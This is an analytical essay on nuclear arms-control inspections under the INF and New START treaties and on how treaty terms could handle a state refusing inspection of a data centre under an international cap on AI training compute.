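The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It was the first superpower treaty to let each country inspect sites on the other's soil, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. Until 2001, each side could make surprise visits to missile sites and keep inspectors at the gates of one factory.

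The Americans monitored the plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, which had built the banned SS-20 missile. The Soviet Union chose to monitor a private factory in Magna, Utah, that had made motors for the American Pershing II. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, an excerpt from an official history of the inspections posted online by the Federation of American Scientists, records that 22 Soviet inspectors reached Utah on 2 July 1988. They began round-the-clock monitoring three days later.

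The two sides spent much of the first year on practical matters. They agreed that the host would build permanent housing and the visitors would pay for it, and the Soviets picked a five-acre site in a nearby town. The Americans and Soviets installed traffic lights, switches and closed-circuit television at the factory gate. According to FAS, the American general in charge told the local press that escorts would accompany the Soviets "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

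Officials at Votkinsk discussed equal treatment of the two teams from the first weeks, but the two sites differed in how much inspectors could learn there. The Utah plant had stopped making Pershing motors before the treaty took effect, while Votkinsk still made other missiles, one of which looked like the SS-20 from the outside. The Americans therefore wanted to use a machine called CargoScan to X-ray railcars leaving Votkinsk. The Soviets objected, and in March 1990 the two sides agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and, according to FAS, still let the machine do what the treaty allowed. A joint commission in Geneva dealt with other complaints from both plants.

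American inspectors spent 13 years at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty, through the collapse of the Soviet Union, and then stayed on under START, a treaty on long-range missiles. The US agency responsible for the inspections told The Moscow Times in 2012 that the cooperation had lasted "through various international climates". Although the agency was praising its own work, the dates support its claim.

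### How New START counted warheads

New START took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, counting those on missiles ready for launch and one for each nuclear bomber. The earlier START treaty had assumed a number of warheads for each launcher, which could be far off. In July 2009 its rules credited the United States with more than 5,900 warheads, while the Pentagon said the country had fewer than 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. To verify actual numbers, each country had to let the other's inspectors look at the top of a nuclear missile.

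The procedure, much of it in the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, worked like this:

1. Twice a year, each side gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads. In between, it sent notifications when a weapon moved or changed status.
2. Each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, a permanent number that its owner applied and reported. If an inspector read a number that was missing from the database, the owner had some explaining to do.
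3. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The inspectors named the base they wanted to see within four hours of landing.
4. Within an hour of that, the host had to freeze the base. It could not take missiles away, start adding or removing warheads, or let submarines leave.
5. At a base with deployed missiles, the host declared how many warheads each one carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted.

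The freeze was much faster than in a chemical weapons challenge inspection, where the host has about a day before it must even record which vehicles leave. It also mattered that the host had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would pick.

Each side could check up to ten missiles a year this way. Suppose Russia was at the limit and secretly added one warhead to 50 of 500 missiles, which would put it about 3% over. The chance that ten random picks include at least one of those missiles is

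1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%,

and over two years it rises to 88%. The real odds would be lower if Russia kept the extra warheads at bases that inspectors seldom chose. Still, Russia would have risked exposure for a small gain.

The inspectors counted the warheads under covers, so they could not study the design. A 2009 American draft of the rules, in a leaked State Department cable, let the host put a cover over each warhead, provided that no cover was big enough to hide two.

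A missile may also carry objects that are not warheads, and the host could prove this with a neutron detector. The two sides first measured the background radiation. If the average background count was B, an object passed as non-nuclear when its own average count was no higher than

B + 4√B.

With a background of 100 counts, the threshold is 140. Random counts usually differ from their average by about its square root, here 10, so a harmless object would almost never fail by chance. The host could shield the real warheads or move them out of sight during the test, while the inspectors watched or sealed the exits so that nobody could swap the object.

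The United States and Russia carried out 328 New START inspections in total, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. The treaty allowed each side 18 a year, or 324 between them in its first nine years, which ended a month before the pandemic stopped the visits. They must therefore have used nearly every inspection available, including in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and the United States imposed sanctions on Russia.

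### From a pandemic pause to a refusal

Russia and the United States agreed to pause New START inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. They extended the treaty in 2021 for five years, the maximum it allowed, but did not resume inspections. In June 2022, four months into the war in Ukraine, the United States declined to prolong the pause, and in early August it announced an inspection. Russia responded by exempting all its facilities from inspection.

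The treaty's protocol let a host temporarily exempt facilities from inspection "in exceptional cases", a clause quoted in DFNC's *Temporary Measures*. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) gave mostly practical reasons for Russia's exemption. It said that America's allies had closed their airspace to planes carrying Russian inspectors and that transit countries had tightened their visa rules, while American inspectors faced neither problem. It also cited the number of COVID-19 cases in the United States. The ministry said Russia wanted "parity and equality" and would lift the exemption as soon as the two sides had solved these problems.

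Russia's complaint about travel deserved an answer, because a right to inspect is of little use to a country whose inspectors cannot reach the sites. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* reports that the United States replied that it was ready to host Russian teams and that they could take commercial flights. Russia never tested this offer, and by June 2023 it had not announced an inspection team since February 2020, according to the State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023).

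The United States also argued that the exemption was meant for specific conditions at specific sites, and Russia had named none. This is the better reading of the clause, because a host that could exempt every site for general reasons would have no real duty to admit anyone.

Over the following months, Russia talked less about flights and more about Ukraine. The treaty's joint commission was due to discuss inspections in Cairo in late November, but Russia called off the meeting shortly beforehand. It said it had made the decision "at the political level", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, and blamed Washington for the poor relations between the two countries. In January 2023 Sergey Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, warned that the treaty "may well fall victim" to American support for Ukraine, the Washington Examiner reported in *Russia blocks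 US arms control inspectors in blow to milestone treaty*. The analyst Hanna Notte told the American broadcaster NPR that the Kremlin was using the treaty to blackmail the United States into dropping that support (Kelemen, 2023).

The United States had also set a condition, though a narrower one. It wanted inspections to resume before it would discuss a successor to New START, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*.

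On 31 January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach of the treaty for refusing inspections and for failing to reschedule the commission's meeting within 45 days. Three weeks later President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal account published for the American Society of International Law, Russia argued that the United States was seeking its "strategic defeat" and that this was a fundamental change from the circumstances in which the two countries had signed. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits and to keep announcing missile launches.

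The United States called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid and took similar steps in response. In March 2023 it withheld its twice-yearly data. In June it stopped most notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and stopped sharing telemetry, the flight data that missiles transmit during tests. It described these steps as reversible and said they were meant to bring Russia back into compliance.

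The US countermeasures failed, probably because Russia had already decided that it could do without access to US sites. Russia had sent no inspectors for three years, so it lost little when the United States cancelled its inspectors' visas. The two countries kept notifying each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement that requires no visits.

### What satellites could still show

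New START barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons from them. The United States could therefore go on counting Russian silos, submarines and bombers from space after the inspections stopped. But satellites cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) lists what was missing:

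- the total number of deployed warheads, and the number at each base;
- notice when missiles went into storage or submarines into long maintenance, which also takes their warheads out of the count;
- the chance to check up to ten missiles a year, and the deterrent effect of those checks.

In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Even a tiny increase would have been a violation, and small changes were the hardest for satellites to detect.

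The United States could still estimate Russia's compliance fairly well after inspections ended. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the State Department judged that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022 and that any earlier excess was not militarily significant. For 2024, the department had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty.

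These estimates presumably relied heavily on earlier declarations and visits, and that information goes out of date. In early 2023, Steven Pifer, an arms control specialist at Stanford, was already warning that a longer gap would raise doubts about whether the United States could deter cheating.

Russia probably lost less information than the United States did. American nuclear budgets and plans are debated publicly, and in May 2023 the United States still published its totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads. Russia no longer knew how many were at each base and could not check the published figure by inspecting missiles. But a state that can learn much of what it needs from the other side's newspapers and hearings has less to lose by ending inspections.

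### After the treaty expired

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Washington instead wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Two days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After those six months, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

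Both countries could quickly expand their deployed arsenals by loading spare warheads onto missiles they already have. Korda (2023) warned of this in *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*, three years before the limits ended. In July 2026 Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said the United States was not yet talking about deploying more warheads but had confirmed it was ready to use this spare capacity, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti. Neither country has inspectors who could check whether the other has started adding warheads.

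In September the Kremlin said US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration contained no arms reductions or timetable for negotiations (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while Russia and the United States are believed to have more than 5,000 each, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

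### Did reciprocity make inspection stable?

A government that expects to send its own inspectors abroad soon has good reason to treat visiting inspectors fairly. If it obstructs them, the other side can obstruct its inspectors in return, without needing a vote or court ruling. The record up to 2020 supports this. The two sides settled the CargoScan dispute within the INF Treaty and kept using nearly all their New START inspections after Russia annexed Crimea.

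Under reciprocal inspections, however, a state that keeps inspectors out loses equivalent access and perhaps little else, so it can decide that some other aim is worth more. Russia had equal access under New START, but the war in Ukraine gave it two reasons to refuse inspectors anyway. American officers at Russian nuclear bases became harder for Moscow to accept, because their government was arming Russia's enemy. Refusing them was also a way to protest and put pressure on Washington.

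The pandemic makes the case harder to judge because inspections had already been stopped for almost two years when Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia only had to leave them suspended, which is much easier than expelling a team or turning one away at the airport, and for six months it did not have to refuse explicitly. If American inspectors had still been visiting Russian bases in February 2022, the visits might have continued for a while. I doubt they would have lasted until 2026, given how openly Russia later tied the treaty to the war.

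Reciprocity therefore seems to protect inspections from disputes about the inspections themselves, and from crises that neither government considers worth losing access over. Russia decided that Ukraine was worth that loss, although it still called New START important and said it would keep to the treaty's limits.

Trump said he and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Xi raised Taiwan during the same visit. If the United States and China inspected each other's data centres, could the inspections continue through a crisis over Taiwan?

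## Treaty terms for a refused AI inspection

Suppose the United States, China and several other countries have banned training runs above 10^26 operations. One member, the host, has declared a data centre of 100,000 chips and says the site only serves users of existing models. Power meters there then show more activity than that work should need, so the inspectorate asks to enter. The host replies that the building also runs military software and that nobody can visit until a security review is over, but it gives no date for the end of the review.

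This host is hypothetical, but Iraq, North Korea and Iran all gave similar answers. The other members can't tell whether the host is cheating, and their options depend mostly on what they wrote into the agreement beforehand.

### How much computing a delay allows

If each H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% use, as assumed earlier, the site performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reaches a total of 10^26 in about 29 days.

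The table applies this rate to delays from earlier cases and from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft would halt work towards AI that far exceeds humans at all mental tasks. It caps training runs at only 10^24 operations, a limit MIRI kept in its 2026 summary.

| Delay | Where the length comes from | Operations at the invented site |
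|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | Time the site needs to reach the draft's cap | 10^24 |
| 24 hours | The draft's deadline for opening a suspected site | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 108 hours | Longest wait after inspectors land, Chemical Weapons Convention | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 24 days | Longest wait under the 2015 Iran deal | 8.3 × 10^25 |
| 29 days | Time the site needs to reach the invented agreement's cap | 10^26 |
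| 12 months | The draft's notice period for withdrawal | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 17 months | Gap in checks on Iran's enriched uranium by November 2026 | 1.8 × 10^27 |

Under a cap of 10^26, a delay of 108 hours allows only 16% of a forbidden run. But a developer can save a partly trained model and resume training during the next delay, so seven such delays would be enough to complete the run. The agreement's terms therefore have to apply to the total hours without inspection rather than to each refusal separately.

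The assumed chip speed is a round number, close to the 989 trillion operations a second that the draft gives for an H100. Chips four times as fast would perform 6.2 × 10^25 operations in 108 hours and reach 10^26 in about a week.

Better algorithms also shorten training time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25, and the site could train it in just over three days.

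In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how long two rival countries' pause in AI development can last when the follower is six months behind. If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. Computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that started cheating at month 24 would need only 5.7 months. As the catch-up time shrinks, deterring a secret advance takes more monitoring, and in the model this costs more than the agreement is worth after month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start.

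Gan's numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. The model also counts only the resources that monitoring uses. It leaves out the secrets a country might lose by admitting inspectors, a risk that caused many of the earlier refusals. Even so, a dispute as long as Iran's would outlast the follower's 12 months.

### What past treaties show about inspectors

In April 2026, about 60 arms-control professionals, researchers and students spent two days studying what old treaties could teach AI governance. They used data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, described in the centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by one team, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

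In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other in 95% of the verification mechanisms, and international bodies carried out 4.9%. In treaties with more members, international bodies carried out 47.4%. These bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. All ten clauses that protected a state's satellites and other sensors from interference were in two-state treaties.

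The team proposes a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, with three layers:

1. A global network would monitor data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with reports that operators volunteer.
2. Inspectors would visit sites when the data looked wrong or a member asked, and would visit the largest sites routinely.
3. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no state had to accuse another.

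The tenfold difference between 4.9% and 47.4% is based on few cases. *Who Watches?*, by a second team (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), reports that states inspected each other in 58 of the 61 two-state mechanisms. That leaves three for international bodies, compared with 18 of the 38 mechanisms in larger treaties. Many of these cases are also not independent, since negotiators reuse old clauses.

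The counts also cover only what negotiators wrote into treaties, not what happened when inspectors asked to enter. Chennery and colleagues found that international bodies were responsible for 9 of 13 challenge procedures, but a procedure counts even if nobody has ever used it. The counts leave out talks that collapsed over inspection, because those produced no treaty. They do show that a large AI agreement with its own inspectorate would have plenty of precedents, but not whether that inspectorate could keep working after a state refused it entry.

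The two teams gave different advice based on the same 99 mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues would start with government oversight of AI laboratories and build an international inspectorate later. A third analysis, from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), covers 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021. It found that 40% of the weapons they regulated had no oversight, so states have often accepted promises without a way to check them.

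### Who can start an inspection

The automatic trigger would help in the invented case because the power readings would start the inspection, and no government would have to risk its relations with the host by accusing it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't request challenge inspections when a violator has a powerful patron. The chemical weapons record gives their proposal even stronger support, since no state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection against any country.

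The best objection is that meters give false alarms. If a country had 500 monitored sites and 1% of them gave a false alarm each month, inspectors would face 60 false alarms a year. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. The first alarm should therefore lead to a request for records, and inspectors should visit only if the reading remains unexplained.

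Meters also can't detect a site that the host never declared. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focused less on hidden chips than on monitoring known ones. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The hypothetical site is too big to hide, but a country could spread the same chips over a dozen buildings. Members therefore still need the right to request an inspection when they suspect a hidden site.

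The draft's right to a challenge inspection is weak because it requires a consensus of the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. The text does not exclude the suspected country from the decision, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is much better, because an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. In a council of two, however, no voting rule can ensure an impartial decision, so the inspection would have to start automatically.

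### Open the site or switch it off

Once a request is made, the agreement needs deadlines. Scher and colleagues propose that a state acknowledge a concern within 36 hours of receiving it and explain itself within five days. If the Council then calls for an inspection, the host has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials from other members may search people and vehicles as they leave, whereas chemical weapons inspectors may not search people. The five days and the 24 hours add up to six days, in which the invented site could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. The wait could be longer, because the Council has no deadline for its own decision.

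Earlier cases show that a deadline settles when a delay becomes a refusal but cannot make the host admit inspectors. Syria held up talks for nearly two years by refusing one visa, which a deadline would have turned into a breach. Russia missed a New START deadline for rescheduling a meeting, and the United States soon declared a breach. Russia then suspended the treaty.

The 24-hour deadline should therefore also apply to the chips. Under the draft, if inspectors can't get enough assurance about how a site is using its hardware, the operator must switch it off and let someone verify that it stays off. In the invented case, the host could either admit inspectors within 24 hours or shut the site down until it was ready to admit them. A shutdown would let an honest host protect its military secrets, though it would lose computing time, and would force a host with a forbidden run to stop it.

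Outsiders can also confirm that a site is shut down more easily than they can check what it is running. A site of this size draws roughly 100 megawatts, based on figures from Koopmanschap and Barten, so switching it off should show up in heat images and power grid data.

The best objection to shutting down a data centre is that people may depend on services it runs, such as hospital software. A bandwidth cap would partly address this by blocking large training runs while letting such services continue. Inspectors would have to check the cap before any dispute began. The draft also lets either Council member veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States or China could cancel an order to shut its own site. However, the draft lets the body's head make urgent changes to the training thresholds for 30 days without approval, and members could extend that power to shutdowns.

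Inspectors must also know when monitoring stops. Each meter or camera could send a signed message every few minutes, so that a missing message would show when the interruption began. The data should leave the site as it is recorded. In 2021 Iran left cameras running but kept the footage, and the IAEA could not use it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method for monitoring, at a single link, everything that passes between a data centre's computers and the outside world. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could develop equipment that both trust, but notes that the available methods vary in maturity.

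A gap in the record shows how long monitoring was off but not what the chips did during that time, and a broken cable can cause a gap even at a compliant site. One solution is to count every unmonitored hour as if the whole site had been training a model, at 1.4 × 10^23 operations an hour. A two-day fault would then use up 7% of a 10^26 limit. Under the draft's cap of 10^24, the same rule would put a compliant site in breach after about seven hours, which leaves almost no room for ordinary faults.

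### Protecting secrets during a visit

The host's military software and a company's model weights both need protection. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The draft lets inspectors review code and data at the site under supervision, with a log of what they open, and forbids them to take storage devices or data away. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a narrower visit, in which inspectors only check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. That might be enough for a routine visit, but it would not let inspectors explain the power readings in the invented case.

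Companies will press for such limits. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. Britain's trials suggest that managed access can protect secrets well.

Scher and colleagues would also give sensitive sites more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. But a host could then hide a forbidden training run in a building it calls military. Iraq similarly declared eight presidential sites off limits during a dispute. An AI agreement could require each country to list its sensitive sites when it joins, cap the total computing capacity at those sites, and bar countries from adding a site after someone has asked to inspect it.

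### Choosing inspectors and limiting what they pass on

The draft requires both the host and the requesting country to approve the inspectors. This could reassure a nervous host, as the mixed body in Myanmar did, but it also gives the host another way to refuse. Iran, for example, lawfully rejected several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. Members should approve a long list of inspectors in advance and not be allowed to remove names once a request arrives. They could also exclude citizens of the host or the requesting country, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

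ASEAN's role in Myanmar would be harder to copy with a regional inspectorate for AI. ASEAN had dealt with the generals for years, and its staff did not have to establish whether the generals were lying. No regional body has the confidence of both the United States and China in the same way. Inspectors from third countries are a more realistic option, provided enough of them know the technology.

The draft also has conflicting rules about where the findings go. Inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the inspectorate must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, without filtering. If the host in the invented case were a third country, it would have to assume that a detailed plan of its data centre would reach both governments.

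American spying in Iraq makes that fear reasonable. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a similar point about Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified pause by the United States and China. Each side must trust the other's "willingness not to exploit inspections for intelligence collection", however good the equipment is.

A better rule would let governments give intelligence to the inspectors but receive only their findings in return. The inspectors would report whether the site had broken the cap and how sure they were, and would leave floor plans, network diagrams and raw records under seal at the site. Scher and colleagues want full sharing because they think neither superpower would accept a verdict it couldn't check. To address this, both governments could send experts to examine the sealed records together. The experts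 would remember what they saw, but their governments would have no copies to add to their targeting files.

### What a refusal should cost

Baker and colleagues mention that if a state won't cooperate, the other parties could presume it has broken the treaty's main rule, or they could treat the refusal itself as a breach. The second option is safer. In the illustrative calculation for Iraq, refusal raised the chance of a violation only to 46%, so a presumption of guilt would have been more likely wrong than right. To prove a refusal, the inspectorate need only show that it asked to enter and was not let in by the deadline.

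The first consequence should be the shutdown described above, because it stops the possible harm without requiring a decision about whether the host is guilty. It would also be expensive for the host. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips last four years, each idle month wastes about $65 million of hardware. A government might accept that loss to protect a military secret, but it would not accept it for long just to protect its pride.

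The host may also refuse to switch off the chips. The draft provides for devices that could disable chips remotely if nobody can verify how their owner is using them. Under Plan A, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, either the United States or China could eventually halt the chips at any time. The inspectors in the earlier cases had no comparable power.

Remote shutdown is a direct response to a refusal, but a rival could use the same switch to cripple a country's economy during a war. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through such devices. That is a sensible safeguard as long as the host's approval isn't required. Current chips also can't resist tampering by a determined state, so an agreement signed soon could not rely on remote shutdown.

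Further consequences could take effect in steps and end when inspectors are let in. Under the draft, only members may buy AI chips, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also discusses a "Secure Chips Agreement". An AI agreement could suspend new deliveries to a member that missed the deadline for access. Donors used a similar condition in Myanmar.

This would work best on countries that buy their chips abroad. It would do little to a country that makes its own, and the 100,000 chips the host already has would keep running even if no more arrived. The suppliers must also keep their commitments. Iraq's leaders came to expect no sanctions relief, whatever they did, and North Korea expelled inspectors soon after its oil deliveries stopped. Members should therefore write down the conditions for restoring the supply, and no single government should be able to withhold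 it after inspectors have finished.

### Attacks on inspected data centres

India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and an AI agreement could protect declared data centres in the same way. The draft instead permits sabotage, seizure and military strikes against AI hardware as a last resort, if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

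Scher and colleagues argue that governments would consider such attacks anyway, so it is better to set limits on them in advance. They also expect the prospect of attack to deter violations. The attacker must explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat has gone, and the Council reviews the attack. Governments must try sanctions and diplomacy first, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". But since the invented site reaches the draft's cap in seven hours, an attacker could call almost any suspicion time-sensitive.

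The draft's precedents are also discouraging, because the bombings of Iraq in 1998 and Iran in 2025 both led to inspectors losing access. If declaring a data centre gives rivals its location and permission to strike it, a government has good reason not to declare it.

A more promising clause would ban attacks on any declared site that admits inspectors or that outsiders can confirm is switched off. A host could then stay protected during a dispute by shutting the site down. The ban would still depend on the attacker's restraint, and no treaty text would have stopped the strikes on Iran. Between nuclear powers, fear of retaliation would probably protect the sites better than the clause would. For smaller countries, the clause might at least help persuade other members to oppose an attack.

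### Leaving the agreement and paying for it

The host might respond to the inspection request by announcing that it is leaving the treaty. North Korea did this in 1993, under a treaty that required three months' notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the 1991 START treaty required six. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable, while inspectors watch.

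A longer notice period for withdrawal helps only if monitoring continues during it. With the cameras off, twelve months would give the hypothetical site time for a dozen forbidden runs. The agreement should state that an open inspection request remains in force after a state gives notice of withdrawal. It should also state that if a state suspends its notice and later revives it, the full notice period starts again, so that no state can reuse an old notice as North Korea did.

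The demand to surrender the chips is probably too much. A government angry enough to leave is unlikely to hand over billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and might skip the notice period. It might accept a duty to keep the meters running and the chips in place for a year, because it would give up much less. The other members would get less security, but they would know when the departing state started training.

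The inspectorate also needs money that a single member can't withhold. Under the draft, the Council's members, at first the United States and China, pay for the regular budget. Unpaid American dues have already contributed to a planned pause in the OPCW's work, just as Syria was giving it access.

A levy on chip sales could replace some of those contributions. At the draft's prices, a 1% levy on the invented site's chips would raise about $31 million, roughly a third of the OPCW's annual budget. Income would fall if sales slowed, so members should also pay a year or two of costs into a reserve when they join. A government could still order its companies not to pay the levy, but the reserve would give the other members time to respond.

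### Where the arms-control analogy fails

Governments owned the missiles that New START covered, but most large data centres belong to companies. In the invented case, the refusal might therefore come from a chief executive even if the government is willing to open the site. The agreement would have to hold the government responsible and require it to pass laws that compel companies to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues point out that the American nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. But those inspectors work for the American government, and companies will object more strongly to foreign ones.

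A company in one country can rent chips in the host country and employ engineers in a third, so several governments may hold part of the evidence. If the host refuses inspectors, a law-abiding customer could still supply its own records, but a cheating customer could stop its run at one site and continue it on rented chips elsewhere. Members therefore need to count the computing each customer uses across all sites, as well as the computing done in each building.

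Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian use, while the same AI chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors who find sarin have therefore found a violation, but inspectors who find chips would still have to judge what a model can do. The methods for judging that would need revision every six to 24 months as the technology changes.

People who can make such judgments are scarce and expensive. The same team puts inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for some senior engineers at leading AI companies. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years. An AI inspectorate could borrow specialists from companies, but those specialists might then be inspecting a competitor or a future employer.

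A late inspection is also less useful for software than for nuclear material. If Iran readmits inspectors, they can weigh its uranium and work out how much is missing. If the invented host opened its data centre after three months, the inspectors might find every chip in place and the forbidden model gone. The host could have copied the weights onto a few drives and moved them to another building. Even if it later handed over a drive and promised that no other copy existed, the inspectors could not check that promise.
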